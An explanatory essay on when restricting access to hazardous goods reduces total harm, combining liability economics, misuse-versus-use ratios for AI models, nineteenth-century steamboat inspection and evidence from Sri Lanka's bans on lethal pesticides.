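# When restricting access to dangerous goods reduces harm: bans, prescriptions and licences, from pesticides to AI models

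## Why some hazards are controlled before anyone is harmed

An access control is any rule on who may obtain something, how much of it, or under what conditions. Pharmacists apply one when they ask for a prescription, as do customs officers when they ask for an export permit. Governments have long restricted access to poisons, medicines, guns and the ingredients of explosives, and some now restrict access to synthetic DNA and artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most buyers have an ordinary purpose and hurt nobody, but the rules bind them as well as the few who would do damage.

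Most countries treat new products more freely than this. Larouche and Yu (2025) write in *Between Permission and Protection* that, since at least the Industrial Revolution, the default has been to let anyone sell an invention until it turns out to conflict with public policy, and to use the law to deal with the damage afterwards. To explain why a government would restrict everyone's access to something most people use safely, economists start from the conditions under which dealing with the damage afterwards works, and ask which hazards do not meet them.

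### When the courts come too late

The usual legal response to damage is liability, which makes whoever causes harm pay the victim. Liability also prevents harm, because people who expect to pay take care. In *Liability for accidents*, Steven Shavell (2008) defines x as what someone spends on care, p(x) as the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h as the harm if an accident happens. The best level of care for society is the one that minimizes x + p(x)h. A person who must pay h after every accident faces the same total, so they choose that level themselves and no official has to calculate it.

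In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984, the Harvard Law School economist Shavell (1983) identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is preferable: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether the injurer would be sued at all, and what each system costs to run.

A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), includes two of the four factors, the ability to pay and the chance of a suit, in its mathematics. An injurer with assets y, who faces a suit with probability q, minimises x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), where x is his spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident and h is the harm. Suppose the harm would be $100 million, the injurer owns $2 million, and victims have a one in four chance of tracing and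 suing him. His expected liability after an accident is then $500,000, or 0.5 per cent of the harm, so he takes only as much care as he would to avoid a $500,000 accident. Courts can correct for a low chance of suit by raising damages to h divided by q, here $400 million, but only if the injurer can pay. The correction therefore fails for injurers who are hard to find and cannot pay the higher damages.

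When a hazard spreads fast and is hard to recall, the person responsible is likely to be unable to pay for the harm and may never be sued. One person with a cheap, dangerous material can do harm worth thousands of times his savings. Companies may be unable to pay too. A contributor to Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that leading AI firms underinvest in safety partly because they could not pay for a catastrophe, and proposes that the whole industry share the unpaid remainder. Shavell's examples of harms that may not lead to a suit are environmental and health risks, where victims may be scattered and the source hard to trace. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) adds foreign adversaries and anonymous offenders, whom a court cannot reach even when it has jurisdiction over the harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds the rules on compensation and responsibility especially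 thin where AI harms cross borders.

A factory owner understands his machines better than a ministry does, and this difference in knowledge is normally a reason to prefer liability to regulation. In Shavell's model, the regulator cannot see how much risk each party poses, so it has to set one standard for everyone, based on the average risk. Safe users then take more precautions than they need, and dangerous users take too few. Access controls likewise apply to everyone because the authority cannot identify dangerous buyers in advance.

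With a poison or a weapon, though, the buyer who knows most about the risk may be the one who intends the harm, so he won't use what he knows to prevent it. A seller sees only a single order, while an agency that collects reports from hospitals and police may see a pattern that no seller or buyer can. Shavell extends his model to cover this case, where regulation can make up for private parties underestimating the danger.

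Administrative cost favours liability after harm over control in advance, because courts spend money only when harm occurs, while a permit office spends it on every applicant. Litigation is expensive, and Shavell cites estimates that the legal system consumes a dollar or more for each dollar that reaches a victim. But administrative cost still weighs heavily against control in advance when a product has millions of harmless buyers and a few dangerous ones. The regulatory burden, meaning the money, delay, lost use and lost privacy that a control imposes on legitimate users and suppliers, falls on all the harmless buyers.

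The four factors do not account for time. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that prevention is more valuable when harm cannot be reversed or arrives before any remedy could. Even a rich defendant who is easily found cannot undo a death. Criminal law helps somewhat, because prison deters some people who have no money to lose, and Shavell lists it among the responses to injurers who cannot pay. It does little to deter someone who expects to escape punishment or does not care about it.

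Policy rarely has to rely on regulation or liability alone. Shavell shows that where the threat of a suit still has some force, the best policy uses both, and the regulatory standard can be lower than it would be if regulation stood alone. Where that threat has almost vanished, liability adds nothing and prevention depends entirely on the standard. This implies that light access controls may be enough where police and courts can still trace a misuser, and that heavier controls are justified only where police and courts cannot keep up with the hazard.

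### From a sales log to a ban

The controls can be roughly ranked by strictness, from those that only record who bought the goods to those that bar almost everyone from buying them.

| Control | What it requires | Who decides | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping | The seller logs the sale and the buyer's name | Nobody in advance; investigators consult the log later | Sellers, in clerical work; buyers, in privacy |
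| Quantity limit | The seller refuses amounts above a cap | A legislature or agency, once for all buyers | People with a legitimate need for more |
| Customer check | The seller verifies who the buyer is and what he wants the product for | The seller, usually under public rules | Sellers; honest buyers who look unusual |
| Prescription | The buyer brings an order from a qualified professional | A doctor or similar professional, case by case | Patients, in fees, time and missed treatment |
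| Licence | The buyer satisfies an authority before buying | A public authority, applicant by applicant | Applicants; taxpayers |
| Ban | Suppliers stop selling, apart from any exemptions | A legislature or agency, once for all buyers | All legitimate users, and the suppliers |

The controls do not always rank in the same order of strictness. A licence that the authority grants to anyone who fills in a form restricts access less than a prescription does in a district without doctors. A sales log mostly raises the chance of tracing a misuser, so it makes liability more effective more than it replaces it. A quantity limit works only if misuse requires more of the product than ordinary use does. Customer checks, prescriptions and licences are all meant to provide the information that Shavell's regulator lacks, so that the rule can apply differently to safe and dangerous buyers. Vetted access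 is an arrangement in which sellers supply only users whose identity and purpose someone has checked.

Gathering that information costs money and takes skill. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that checks close to the user can be precise, but shift enforcement onto businesses that may lack the resources or the incentive to do it well. A shop, for example, loses a sale each time it refuses a customer. They also compare who pays under prevention and under liability. Suppliers pay first for prevention and usually pass the cost on to their customers. Under liability, the victim bears the loss until a court awards compensation, if it ever does. A poor victim, or a large group who each lose a little, may never sue.

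### What a control does to total harm

Under harm reduction, a government judges a control by the total harm that results, rather than by how many people still use the product. *Setting goals for drug policy*, a paper on illegal drugs, recommends minimising the total harm from production, distribution, consumption and control, with lower use as a principal means. That total includes the harm done by enforcement.

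The psychologist Robert MacCoun, in *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998), separated three strategies: persuade people not to take part in a risky activity, persuade them to do it less, or make it less damaging when they do it. With the economist Peter Reuter he later turned the idea into a formula, which the National Academies' *Principles of Harm Reduction* sets out:

total harm = harm per use × intensity of use per user × number of users

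The product of the last two terms is the amount of use, so total harm = harm per use × amount of use. Policy can change either factor, but changing one often affects the other.

Suppose people use a product 1,000 times a year, with 2 injuries per 100 uses, causing 20 injuries. A ban cuts use by 40 per cent, to 600. The remaining users buy from illegal sellers whose product has no label and varies in strength, and injuries rise to 4 per 100 uses. The total is then 24 injuries, a fifth more than before the ban. When a ban cuts use by 40 per cent, it lowers total harm only if harm per use stays below 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times its old level.

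Suppose instead that the product stays on sale in a safer version that causes 0.5 injuries per 100 uses. If people worry less and use doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, total injuries still fall from 20 to 10. Use would have to quadruple before the safer version caused as many injuries as the old one. These figures are invented, but the National Academies chapter describes three ways in which lower danger can raise the number of users: more people start, fewer stop, and more of those who stopped begin again. Whether the extra use outweighs the extra safety has to be measured, and the answer can differ from one product to the next.

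Three things tend to upset a control's arithmetic:

- Substitution is a switch to another product, source or method. It helps if the replacement does less harm and hurts if, as in the example of the ban, it does more. A count that covers only the restricted product will miss it.
- Diversion is the leak of a lawfully supplied product to people who were not meant to have it: a patient sells his tablets, or a licensed buyer passes on his stock. Stricter rules at the counter do little about a leak further along.
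- Dispersal is the spread of a hazard beyond the places where anyone can control it, by transport, copying or independent production. After it, the rule binds mainly the people who choose to obey.

MacCoun and Reuter's formula has no term for benefit. Banning a useful product could reduce total harm to zero and still be a mistake, so deciding whether to restrict a product also requires weighing the misuse prevented against the legitimate use lost (the misuse-use trade-off).

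### Steamboats and their inspectors

A control written into law also has to be applied in practice. Boilers exploded on nineteenth-century American steamboats, whose owners competed on speed, and for decades no safety law covered them. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the *Washington University Law Review*, traces the three Acts that Congress passed in response.

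In April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, and reports listed about 150 people as killed or missing. Within three months Congress passed the Act of 1838, which required owners to obtain an inspection licence. District judges, who knew little about boilers, appointed the inspectors. Most people who understood steamboats had a financial interest in building them, which disqualified them as inspectors. The Act did not define a safe boiler, and it required "suitable" lifeboats without specifying how many. When the *Henry Clay* was wrecked on the Hudson in July 1852, she had about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died. She probably held a valid licence, because carrying passengers without one was a manslaughter offence and a court acquitted her surviving officers.

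Congress passed a second Act 33 days after the wreck. It prescribed boiler materials and pressure tests, fixed the amount of lifesaving equipment, and required licences for pilots and engineers, but left enforcement to local officials. In April 1865 the *Sultana* set off up the Mississippi with a badly patched boiler and more than 2,400 people aboard, far beyond its capacity. The boiler exploded and over 1,700 people died. The 1852 standards already prohibited running a boiler in that condition, so stricter standards would not have saved anyone. The Act of 1871 changed enforcement by creating a federal Steamboat Inspection Service with uniform qualifications for inspectors, regular inspections and the power to limit passenger numbers.

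Famous wrecks are weaker evidence than an accident rate. According to the note, even the 1838 Act may have made travel somewhat safer, which was the only aim stated in its title. But the Act's inspection licence looked strict on paper and was weak in practice, so comparing controls by name alone is misleading.

### The case against asking permission first

Critics of advance control think it goes wrong even when the inspectors are good. Larouche and Yu contrast the permissive default with a "protective approach" modelled on the regulation of medicines. A company may not sell a new drug until trials have satisfied an authority that it is safe, effective and of consistent quality. Regulators can err by letting a harmful product through or by keeping a good one out. Compared with the permissive approach, the protective approach accepts losing more good products in order to let fewer harmful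 ones through.

Critics of prior approval complain partly that the products lost to it are hard to see. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that American drug rules could add to death and illness because costly trials delay useful medicines, a problem later called "drug lag". Larouche and Yu add that the authority starts with far less information than the inventor, before any ordinary customer has used the product. In most sectors that require approval, they write, the evidence takes years and hundreds of millions of dollars or euros to produce. Approval doesn't guarantee safety either. An old estimate, extrapolated from American data, is that adverse reactions to medicines kill almost 200,000 people a year in the European Union.

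Another objection is that when nobody can yet measure a new risk, regulators manage the ones they already know. *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, uses the early motor car as its example. Rules in Europe and the United States required a man with a red flag to walk in front of each car, which held it to walking pace and so removed its main advantage. Legislators had based their idea of the danger on runaway horses. On this view, because the public trusts the flag, it puts off learning to live with traffic. A post from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, makes the related point that an approval system requires officials to decide beforehand which risks are acceptable, whereas liability can work while people still disagree.

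Some of these arguments for liability are weaker than they first appear. Larouche and Yu answer Peltzman that society bears the burden of sorting good inventions from bad ones under either approach, through trials before sale or through injuries and lawsuits after it. A different LawAI commentary favours liability but includes the concession that every programme to reduce AI risk relies, at least implicitly, on an estimate of that risk. Liability also does not always leave innovators freer. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue that courts make mistakes, that unpredictable lawsuits deter firms from useful activities, and that a safety standard set in advance can encourage firms to take up those activities if compliance reduces their liability.

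The objection that too little is known applies more strongly to some hazards than to others. When hospitals have counted poisonings from a product for years, the danger is well documented, though the effect of a restriction may still be uncertain. For a new technology whose worst outcome has never happened, experts disagree about the size of the danger itself. Drug approval is also stricter than most access controls, because it keeps an unapproved medicine off the whole market. A licence or a customer check lets some people use the product while evidence is gathered, and a government can relax or tighten the control in response.

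## How to weigh the misuse prevented against the use lost

In 2023 two AI governance researchers, Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell, published a test for weighing the misuse a restriction prevents against the use it blocks. The test includes the benefit of legitimate use, which MacCoun and Reuter's formula leaves out. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell) summarises the argument for general readers, and *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025) is the journal version. Anderljung and Hazell wrote about AI systems, but the same arithmetic works for any product that most people use legitimately and a few misuse.

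### The two ratios

The value ratio compares the harm a product does with the good it does, before anyone controls it:

value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)

The average harm and the average benefit both include effects on people other than the user. For example, if academics lose access to an AI model, the public loses the benefit of any faults those academics would have found in it. A value ratio of 1 means that the average harm and the average benefit are equal.

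The targetedness ratio describes the control:

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

The first fraction measures how well the control distinguishes misuse from ordinary use. The second, the "effectiveness ratio", compares the control's effect on the misuse and the ordinary use that it catches. For example, a customer check might stop a poisoner but delay an honest buyer by only a day.

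Multiplying the two ratios gives the result. Write H for the total harm from misuse and B for the total benefit from legitimate use, and let the control remove a share h of the harm and a share b of the benefit. The value ratio is then H/B and the targetedness ratio is h/b, so:

value ratio × targetedness ratio = (h × H) ÷ (b × B) = harm avoided ÷ legitimate benefit lost

Above 1, the control prevents more harm than the legitimate value it destroys.

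The 2023 preprint defines the targetedness ratio inconsistently. Its formula divides the percentage fall in harm from misuse by the percentage fall in the value of use, but its definition in words reverses the two. The formula is the right version, because the preprint treats a high ratio as desirable, and only the formula gives a better-targeted control a higher score.

### A worked example

Suppose a product has a million legitimate users, who each gain $100 a year from it, and 100 misusers, who each do $200,000 of harm a year. The benefit is $100 million a year and the harm is $20 million, so the value ratio of harm to benefit is 0.2. A control passes the test only if the share of the harm it removes is more than five times the share of the benefit it removes.

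Suppose the government requires customer checks, which catch 60 per cent of misusers. Some of those misusers switch to other products or sellers, which halves the reduction in harm, so the checks avoid 30 per cent of the harm, or $6 million. They also affect 3 per cent of legitimate users, who lose 80 per cent of their benefit, or $2.4 million. The targetedness ratio is (60 ÷ 3) × (50 ÷ 80) = 12.5. Multiplying it by 0.2, the ratio of total harm to total benefit without the checks, gives 2.5, so the checks avoid $2.50 of harm for each $1 of benefit lost.

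The checks affect 30,000 honest users to catch 60 misusers, or 500 honest users for each misuser. The checks are still worthwhile because catching one misuser avoids $100,000 of harm, while the 500 honest users lose $80 each, or $40,000 together. An official who looked only at the error rate would probably reject them.

Suppose the government chooses a blanket prescription rule instead. It has the same effect on misuse, but the fees and lost time reduce each user's benefit by 20 per cent, or $20. Across a million users the loss is $20 million, so the result is 0.3. Under the preprint's verbal definition, the ranking of the two controls would be reversed, with about 0.13 for the prescription rule and 0.016 for the checks.

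Halving the saving to account for substitution is the easiest step to leave out. Without it, the checks would seem to avoid $12 million and score 5. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a similar correction by advising evaluators to ask how an AI model changes a credible path to harm, given the skills and resources a person already has.

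### When the hazard spreads during the year

Neither ratio accounts for time, and the example assumes that the checks work equally well all year. Suppose instead that the hazard disperses after four months, so that refusing a sale no longer stops anyone. If the harm accrues evenly, the checks avoid only $2 million of it, a third of the $6 million, but they continue to burden honest users for as long as the rule stays in force.

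| Control | Harm avoided | Benefit lost | Ratio | Net gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks, no dispersal | $6m | $2.4m | 2.5 | +$3.6m |
| Blanket prescription rule, no dispersal | $6m | $20m | 0.3 | −$14m |
| Customer checks kept all year, dispersal after four months | $2m | $2.4m | 0.8 | −$0.4m |
| Customer checks withdrawn at four months | $2m | $0.8m | 2.5 | +$1.2m |

If a hazard takes 4.8 months to spread, a check that stays in force for the whole year does as much good as harm. If the government can withdraw the check promptly once the hazard has spread, the check does more good than harm however soon that happens, at least if setting it up costs nothing. But officials may not notice at once that a hazard has spread, and rules seldom lapse unless they include an expiry date.

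The table also shows why the ratio isn't enough on its own. The checks have a ratio of 2.5 whether they work all year or the government withdraws them after four months, but the net gain is three times as large if they work all year. In *Advice on guidance*, a review of a draft revision of the US government's guidelines on regulatory analysis, Blomquist (2025) endorses the warning that benefit-cost ratios are "not meaningful indicators of net benefits". Under a presidential order of 1993, American agencies are to choose the approach with the largest net benefits. The ratio shows whether a control is worth having, but choosing between several controls requires comparing their net benefits in dollars.

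In practice, access to a hazard may spread gradually. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes policies aimed at the most advanced AI systems, which remain expensive to build, from those aimed at a fixed level of capability, which soon becomes cheap to reproduce. She compares the second kind to controlling nuclear weapons in an imaginary world where building one takes less uranium every year. Inspectors would begin by watching a few enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. As the capability spreads, the benefit lost to the restriction rises each month while the harm avoided falls. The restriction should end when the benefit lost in a month exceeds the harm avoided that month, even if its total effect since the beginning is still positive.

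A short-lived control can do more good than the table shows. Toner calls the interval between a dangerous capability's first appearance in a leading AI model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and values it because it gives people time to build defences. In the invented example, harm in the eight months after dispersal would total about $13.3 million. If defenders used the delay to prepare something that cut this by 30 per cent, they would save another $4 million, twice what the checks avoided directly. The delay would bring no extra saving if defenders did nothing with it. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, or the defences too hard to build, to prevent huge damage.

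Waiting has another advantage when mistakenly allowing access would be hard to reverse, because a government can still lift a check later. Anderljung and Hazell point out that a developer cannot undo the open release of an AI system, even if severe harm follows.

### Capability, harm, response

Access controls are only one way to reduce misuse. Anderljung and Hazell describe a "Misuse Chain" of three stages, and a policy can act at each one. Someone first gains a dangerous capability, then uses it to cause harm, and finally faces the consequences while victims seek a remedy. With sexual deepfakes, a developer can block its image generator from making them, a social media company can stop them from circulating, and the police can prosecute the person responsible.

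They advise governments and developers to prefer controls at later stages where those work. A platform or a court can see what somebody made and did with it, whereas a developer or a shopkeeper has to guess. Early controls tend to block whole classes of use. If a developer stops a chatbot from producing any text about violence, for example, a novelist loses the use of it, as do the people who meant harm.

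Measures at the later stages can be very effective. Anyone can send email without a licence, but researchers at Microsoft and Google estimated in 2012 that people would see 300 times as much spam if firms did not invest in stopping it. US law caps a cardholder's liability for a fraudulent payment at $50, which gives banks a reason to invest in security. By contrast, defence against nuclear weapons is poor and retaliation risks escalation, so governments try to stop other countries and groups from acquiring them.

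This sequence leads to three conditions under which restricting a capability is most justified: measures at the later stages are insufficient, the potential harm is large, and someone can restrict access in a targeted way. In their summary, Anderljung and Hazell ask for "some or all" of these. The abstract of the article by Anderljung and colleagues joins them with "and", which suggests that all three must hold. If all three are necessary, no blunt ban can qualify, however large the potential harm. The arithmetic fits "some or all" better, because a high enough value ratio can make up for poor targeting. At a value ratio of 4, the blanket prescription rule in the example would score 6.

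Neither ratio accounts for how well later measures work, so the starting figure for harm has to exclude what they already prevent. If police and hospitals already prevent half of the $20 million, only $10 million is left for the customer checks to reduce. The checks then prevent $3 million of harm, and the result falls from 2.5 to 1.25. If the later measures prevented 70 per cent, the result would be 0.75 and the checks would fail the test. A government that ignores later measures when it estimates the harm will count some of the same savings twice.

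Technical and administrative work can improve targeting more directly than it can the other conditions. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that an AI system sort sensitive requests into categories and answer only if the user's verified credentials match the category. The proposal leaves open how verification would work and how to define the categories. Those details determine how many honest users would be wrongly refused, so the proposal does not yet support the claim in its title.

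### Harms that are rare and very large

The hypothetical product causes steady harm, which hospitals or police could count. But for some hazards, nearly all the expected harm comes from an event that has never happened, so a policymaker has to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the harm AI could add by helping an individual or a very small group start an epidemic. He multiplies estimates of how many people could carry out such an attack, how many would try, how often they would succeed and how many people would die. If future AI systems gave attackers substantial help and nobody took further precautions, he estimates that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. This would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, a harm of roughly $100 billion. His central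 estimate of total deaths with AI assistance is 14,000 a year, with a very wide 90 per cent interval of 1,200 to 305,000. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) who reviewed the work gave a median of 8,000.

Forecasters disagree even more about the baseline probability of a major human-caused outbreak. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters and specialists for the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range.

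A spread like that can reverse the result in the example. Suppose the product also carries a small yearly chance of a disaster costing $100 billion, and the blanket prescription rule cuts that chance by 30 per cent, as it does ordinary misuse. At a yearly chance of 0.005 per cent, the disaster adds $5 million to the expected harm, and the rule still fails with a score of about 0.4. At 1 per cent it adds $1 billion, and the rule scores about 15. Fees, waiting times and ordinary misuse, which could be measured, then hardly affect whether the rule passes.

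Evidence can narrow the disagreement. Parry and colleagues also asked their forecasters to predict the results of a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2 per cent did. Superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least, though the ranking is uncertain because the groups of forecasters were small. The forecasters who answered again after learning the results gave a median outbreak risk of 0.2 per cent, and their answers were closer together. Their large error about an eight-week experiment is a reason to be cautious about their estimates for events that no experiment can test. The trial also doesn't show how dangerous later models could be.

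The effect of a control on a rare harm is also a matter of judgement. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.25 per cent if AI gave half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill. Safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of DNA orders lowered that estimate to 0.4 per cent, but nobody has observed such a reduction. The people most likely to cause a catastrophe may also be the most determined to get round a control. If so, a measure that removes 30 per cent of ordinary misuse removes much less of the worst kind.

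The same problem arises for technology as a whole. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) compares the benefits of faster science to health and income with the risk that it brings engineered pandemics sooner. Assuming no catastrophe could end civilisation, Clancy finds that the benefits are larger as long as the new dangers add less than about 0.15 per cent a year to mortality, and the forecasts he considers best are well below that. Once he includes extinction, the result depends on which forecasts he uses, because specialists' estimates of the annual extinction risk are 140 times those of superforecasters. With the specialists' figures, one version of his model finds faster science harmful on balance if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, it would be harmful only if the future had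 an extremely high value. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but this is his own judgement rather than a result of the model.

Policymakers can use break-even analysis instead of relying on a single forecast. NOAA, the US agency for oceans and weather, defines it as estimating the smallest value of the unquantified benefits that would cover the unquantified costs. The same method works for an uncertain probability. If only ordinary misuse is counted, the prescription rule loses $14 million a year. It makes up that loss if the yearly chance of the $100 billion disaster exceeds about 0.047 per cent, or 1 in 2,100. Officials still have to judge whether the true chance is above that threshold, but they don't need to know it precisely.

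A rule that passes this test can still be the wrong choice. The customer checks prevent as much misuse as the prescription rule and cost legitimate users $17.6 million less, so they are better however likely a disaster is. To be preferable, the prescription rule would have to prevent at least $17.6 million more harm than the checks. A very large potential harm justifies a broad control only when no more targeted one would work as well, and it also justifies spending more to find a targeted one.

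### Who pays, and who is missing from the sum

Neither ratio includes the cost of running the control. In the example, the checks produce a net gain of $3.6 million from a million legitimate users, so they stop being worthwhile if verification costs more than $3.60 a user. Loss of privacy can also reverse the result. The calculation counts no loss for the 970,000 legitimate users who pass the check, though each has handed over personal details. If each would have paid $4 to avoid that, the total loss would be about $6.3 million and the ratio would fall just below 1.

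The result also depends on what counts as misuse, because a use counted as misuse becomes a harm to prevent instead of a benefit to protect. Two analysts with the same data could disagree about a control only because they define misuse differently. On a liberal view, a restriction is justified only to prevent accidents or, where proportionate, violations of other people's rights, and uses that officials merely dislike count as benefits.

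The people who lose from a control are often different from those it protects. In the example, 30,000 people lose $80 each so that others escape $6 million of harm, and the total is the same whether those 30,000 are chosen at random or are the same people every year. False alarms are likely to fall on buyers with unusual orders, foreign documents or no fixed address. Losing $80 also matters more to someone poor. American guidance has long called for agencies to break down a rule's effects by social and economic group. But in its comments on the draft that Blomquist reviewed, the research and advocacy group Equitable Growth (2023) complained that agencies rarely do so in any meaningful way.

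## Pesticide bans in Sri Lanka

In 1995 Sri Lanka had about 47 suicides per 100,000 people, one of the highest rates in the world. Pesticides accounted for roughly four in five of these deaths. Many farming families kept highly toxic pesticides at home, and self-harm in a crisis is often impulsive.

Customer checks could do little to prevent pesticide suicides. The people at risk were farmers and their relatives, who had an ordinary reason to own pesticides, so shopkeepers had no suspicious orders to refuse. Liability could not help either, because the person harmed was the user. Sri Lanka therefore restricted products instead of buyers, withdrawing the most lethal pesticides from farming in stages and leaving the rest on sale.

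### How the bans came about

*Policymaking 'under the radar'* (Pearson, Zwi and colleagues, 2013) traces the policy through documents and interviews with 14 people who knew it well. The government first restricted imports to save foreign currency, and later to protect the environment, rather than to prevent suicide. After it opened the economy in 1977, many more pesticides came onto the market, and the suicide rate rose from 17 per 100,000 that year to 47 in 1995. A 1980 Act regulated the import and sale of pesticides and set up a technical committee with members from the health, labour and environmental authorities as well as agriculture.

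Between 1984 and 1995 the government banned all products in Class I, the most toxic group in the World Health Organization's (WHO's) classification. Farmers then switched to an insecticide from a supposedly safer class. It caused an epidemic of severe poisonings (Manuweera, Eddleston and colleagues, 2008, *Do Targeted Bans of Insecticides to Prevent Deaths from Self-Poisoning*), and by 1998 the government had banned it too. In 2008 the government announced the withdrawal of two more insecticides and a weedkiller, which it phased out by cutting the import quota by a third each year.

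The bans were easier to adopt and enforce because Sri Lanka imports all its pesticides. Officials could stop a product at the border, and no domestic manufacturer lobbied against the bans. Pearson and colleagues also found that farmers had very little say in the decisions, which helped the committee act quickly but means that officials may not have heard about some of the drawbacks.

### Why three products mattered so much

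The committee chose the three products based on hospital records. In *Acute Human Lethal Toxicity of Agricultural Pesticides*, Dawson, Eddleston and colleagues (2010) followed 9,302 people admitted to two rural hospitals for pesticide self-poisoning between 2002 and 2008. The three products accounted for 17.6 per cent of the admissions and 47 per cent of the deaths, or about 58 per cent of the deaths in which the product was identified.

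WHO's hazard classes would not have singled out these three products. The classes are based mainly on tests in rats, and all three were in the same "moderately hazardous" class as other pesticides that killed a far smaller proportion of patients.

A ban can save lives by lowering the share of poisonings that are fatal (harm per use, in MacCoun and Reuter's terms), even if the number of poisonings (the amount of use) stays the same. Dawson and colleagues modelled this effect for 7,461 patients who had taken a known product, of whom 769 died. They estimated that 423 would have died, 45 per cent fewer, if the three products had been unavailable and the same number of people had taken the remaining products in the usual proportions.

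The prediction depends heavily on what replaces the banned products. With the most toxic substitutes the model gives 516 deaths, a fall of a third, and with the least toxic it gives 351, a fall of 54 per cent. (The paper's text puts the upper end at 65 per cent, which does not match its own table.)

Between 2004 and 2010, hospital admissions for poisoning rose across Sri Lanka, but a smaller share of pesticide admissions ended in death. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* (Knipe, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2014) reports that admissions for all kinds of poisoning rose from 328 to 463 per 100,000 men and from 270 to 421 per 100,000 women. Deaths per 100 pesticide admissions fell from 9.7 to 4.6 among men and from 4.1 to 2.0 among women. Hospitals counted some transferred patients twice, which makes the death rates look lower than they were, but the counting method did not change during the period.

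### The evaluation of the 2008–2011 bans

Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, used national police records to estimate the effect of the bans. They fitted a model to suicides from 2001 to 2010, accounting for age and sex, then extended the trend to 2015 and compared it with the suicides police recorded.

| Suicides | Rate per 100,000 in 2011 | Rate per 100,000 in 2015 | 2015 compared with the projected trend |
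|---|---|---|---|
| By pesticide | 8.5 | 4.2 | 51% lower (937 fewer deaths) |
| By other methods | 9.9 | 10.1 | 23% higher (394 more deaths) |
| All | 18.3 | 14.3 | 14% lower (495 fewer deaths) |

The overall suicide rate fell by 21 per cent between 2011 and 2015. The rate was already declining, so some of that fall would probably have happened without the bans. The 2015 rate was 14 per cent below the earlier trend, which is a better estimate of the bans' effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this difference is 191 to 828 fewer deaths that year.

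Accounting for the trend also makes substitution appear larger. Suicides by other methods rose by only 2 per cent, but the model had projected a decline, so they were 23 per cent above the projection. These 394 additional deaths offset about two-fifths of the 937 fewer pesticide deaths. The rows do not add up exactly because Knipe and colleagues fitted a separate model to each.

A baseline that runs to 2010 includes the first years of the phase-out, so it may understate the effect. When Knipe and colleagues ended the baseline in 2007, total suicides in 2015 were 26 per cent below the projection. The excess in suicides by other methods also grew, to 50 per cent.

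*Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* (Weerasinghe, Pearson and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that the suicide rate had fallen by 70 per cent since 1995, mainly because of pesticide regulation, and that 93,000 people were alive as a result. This estimate is much less certain than the figure for 2015, because it depends on how many people would have died over two decades without the bans and starts from the year in which the rate peaked.

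### What farmers bought instead

Weerasinghe and colleagues also looked at which products had replaced the banned ones. They used hospital, police, coroners' and court records to examine 337 suicides between 2011 and 2016 in part of one farming district. Pesticides caused 193 of the deaths, and the researchers could identify the product in 105 of these. Two insecticides caused 59 of those 105 deaths, or 56 per cent. In a hospital study in the same province in 2002–2008, the same two had caused 7 per cent of pesticide suicides.

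The 2008–2011 bans explain only part of this. In 2014 the government also withdrew a common, less toxic insecticide over concerns about other health effects. Farmers appear to have replaced it with the two insecticides, which are more dangerous in a poisoning. Weerasinghe and colleagues think suicides would have fallen faster if the less toxic product had stayed on sale. By contrast, they recorded no deaths from the weedkiller that seems to have taken over its market.

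A larger hospital study supports this account. *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 79,780 self-poisoning patients at ten hospitals from 2002 to 2019, looking for sudden changes after two sets of bans. After the 2008–2011 bans, which targeted the deadliest products, pesticides' share of all poisonings dropped by 15 per cent, adjusted for age and sex, and deaths per pesticide poisoning dropped by 67 per cent. After bans on less toxic products took effect in 2015, pesticides' share did not change, and deaths per pesticide poisoning rose to about twice the level implied by the earlier pattern (confidence interval 1.4 to 2.8 times).

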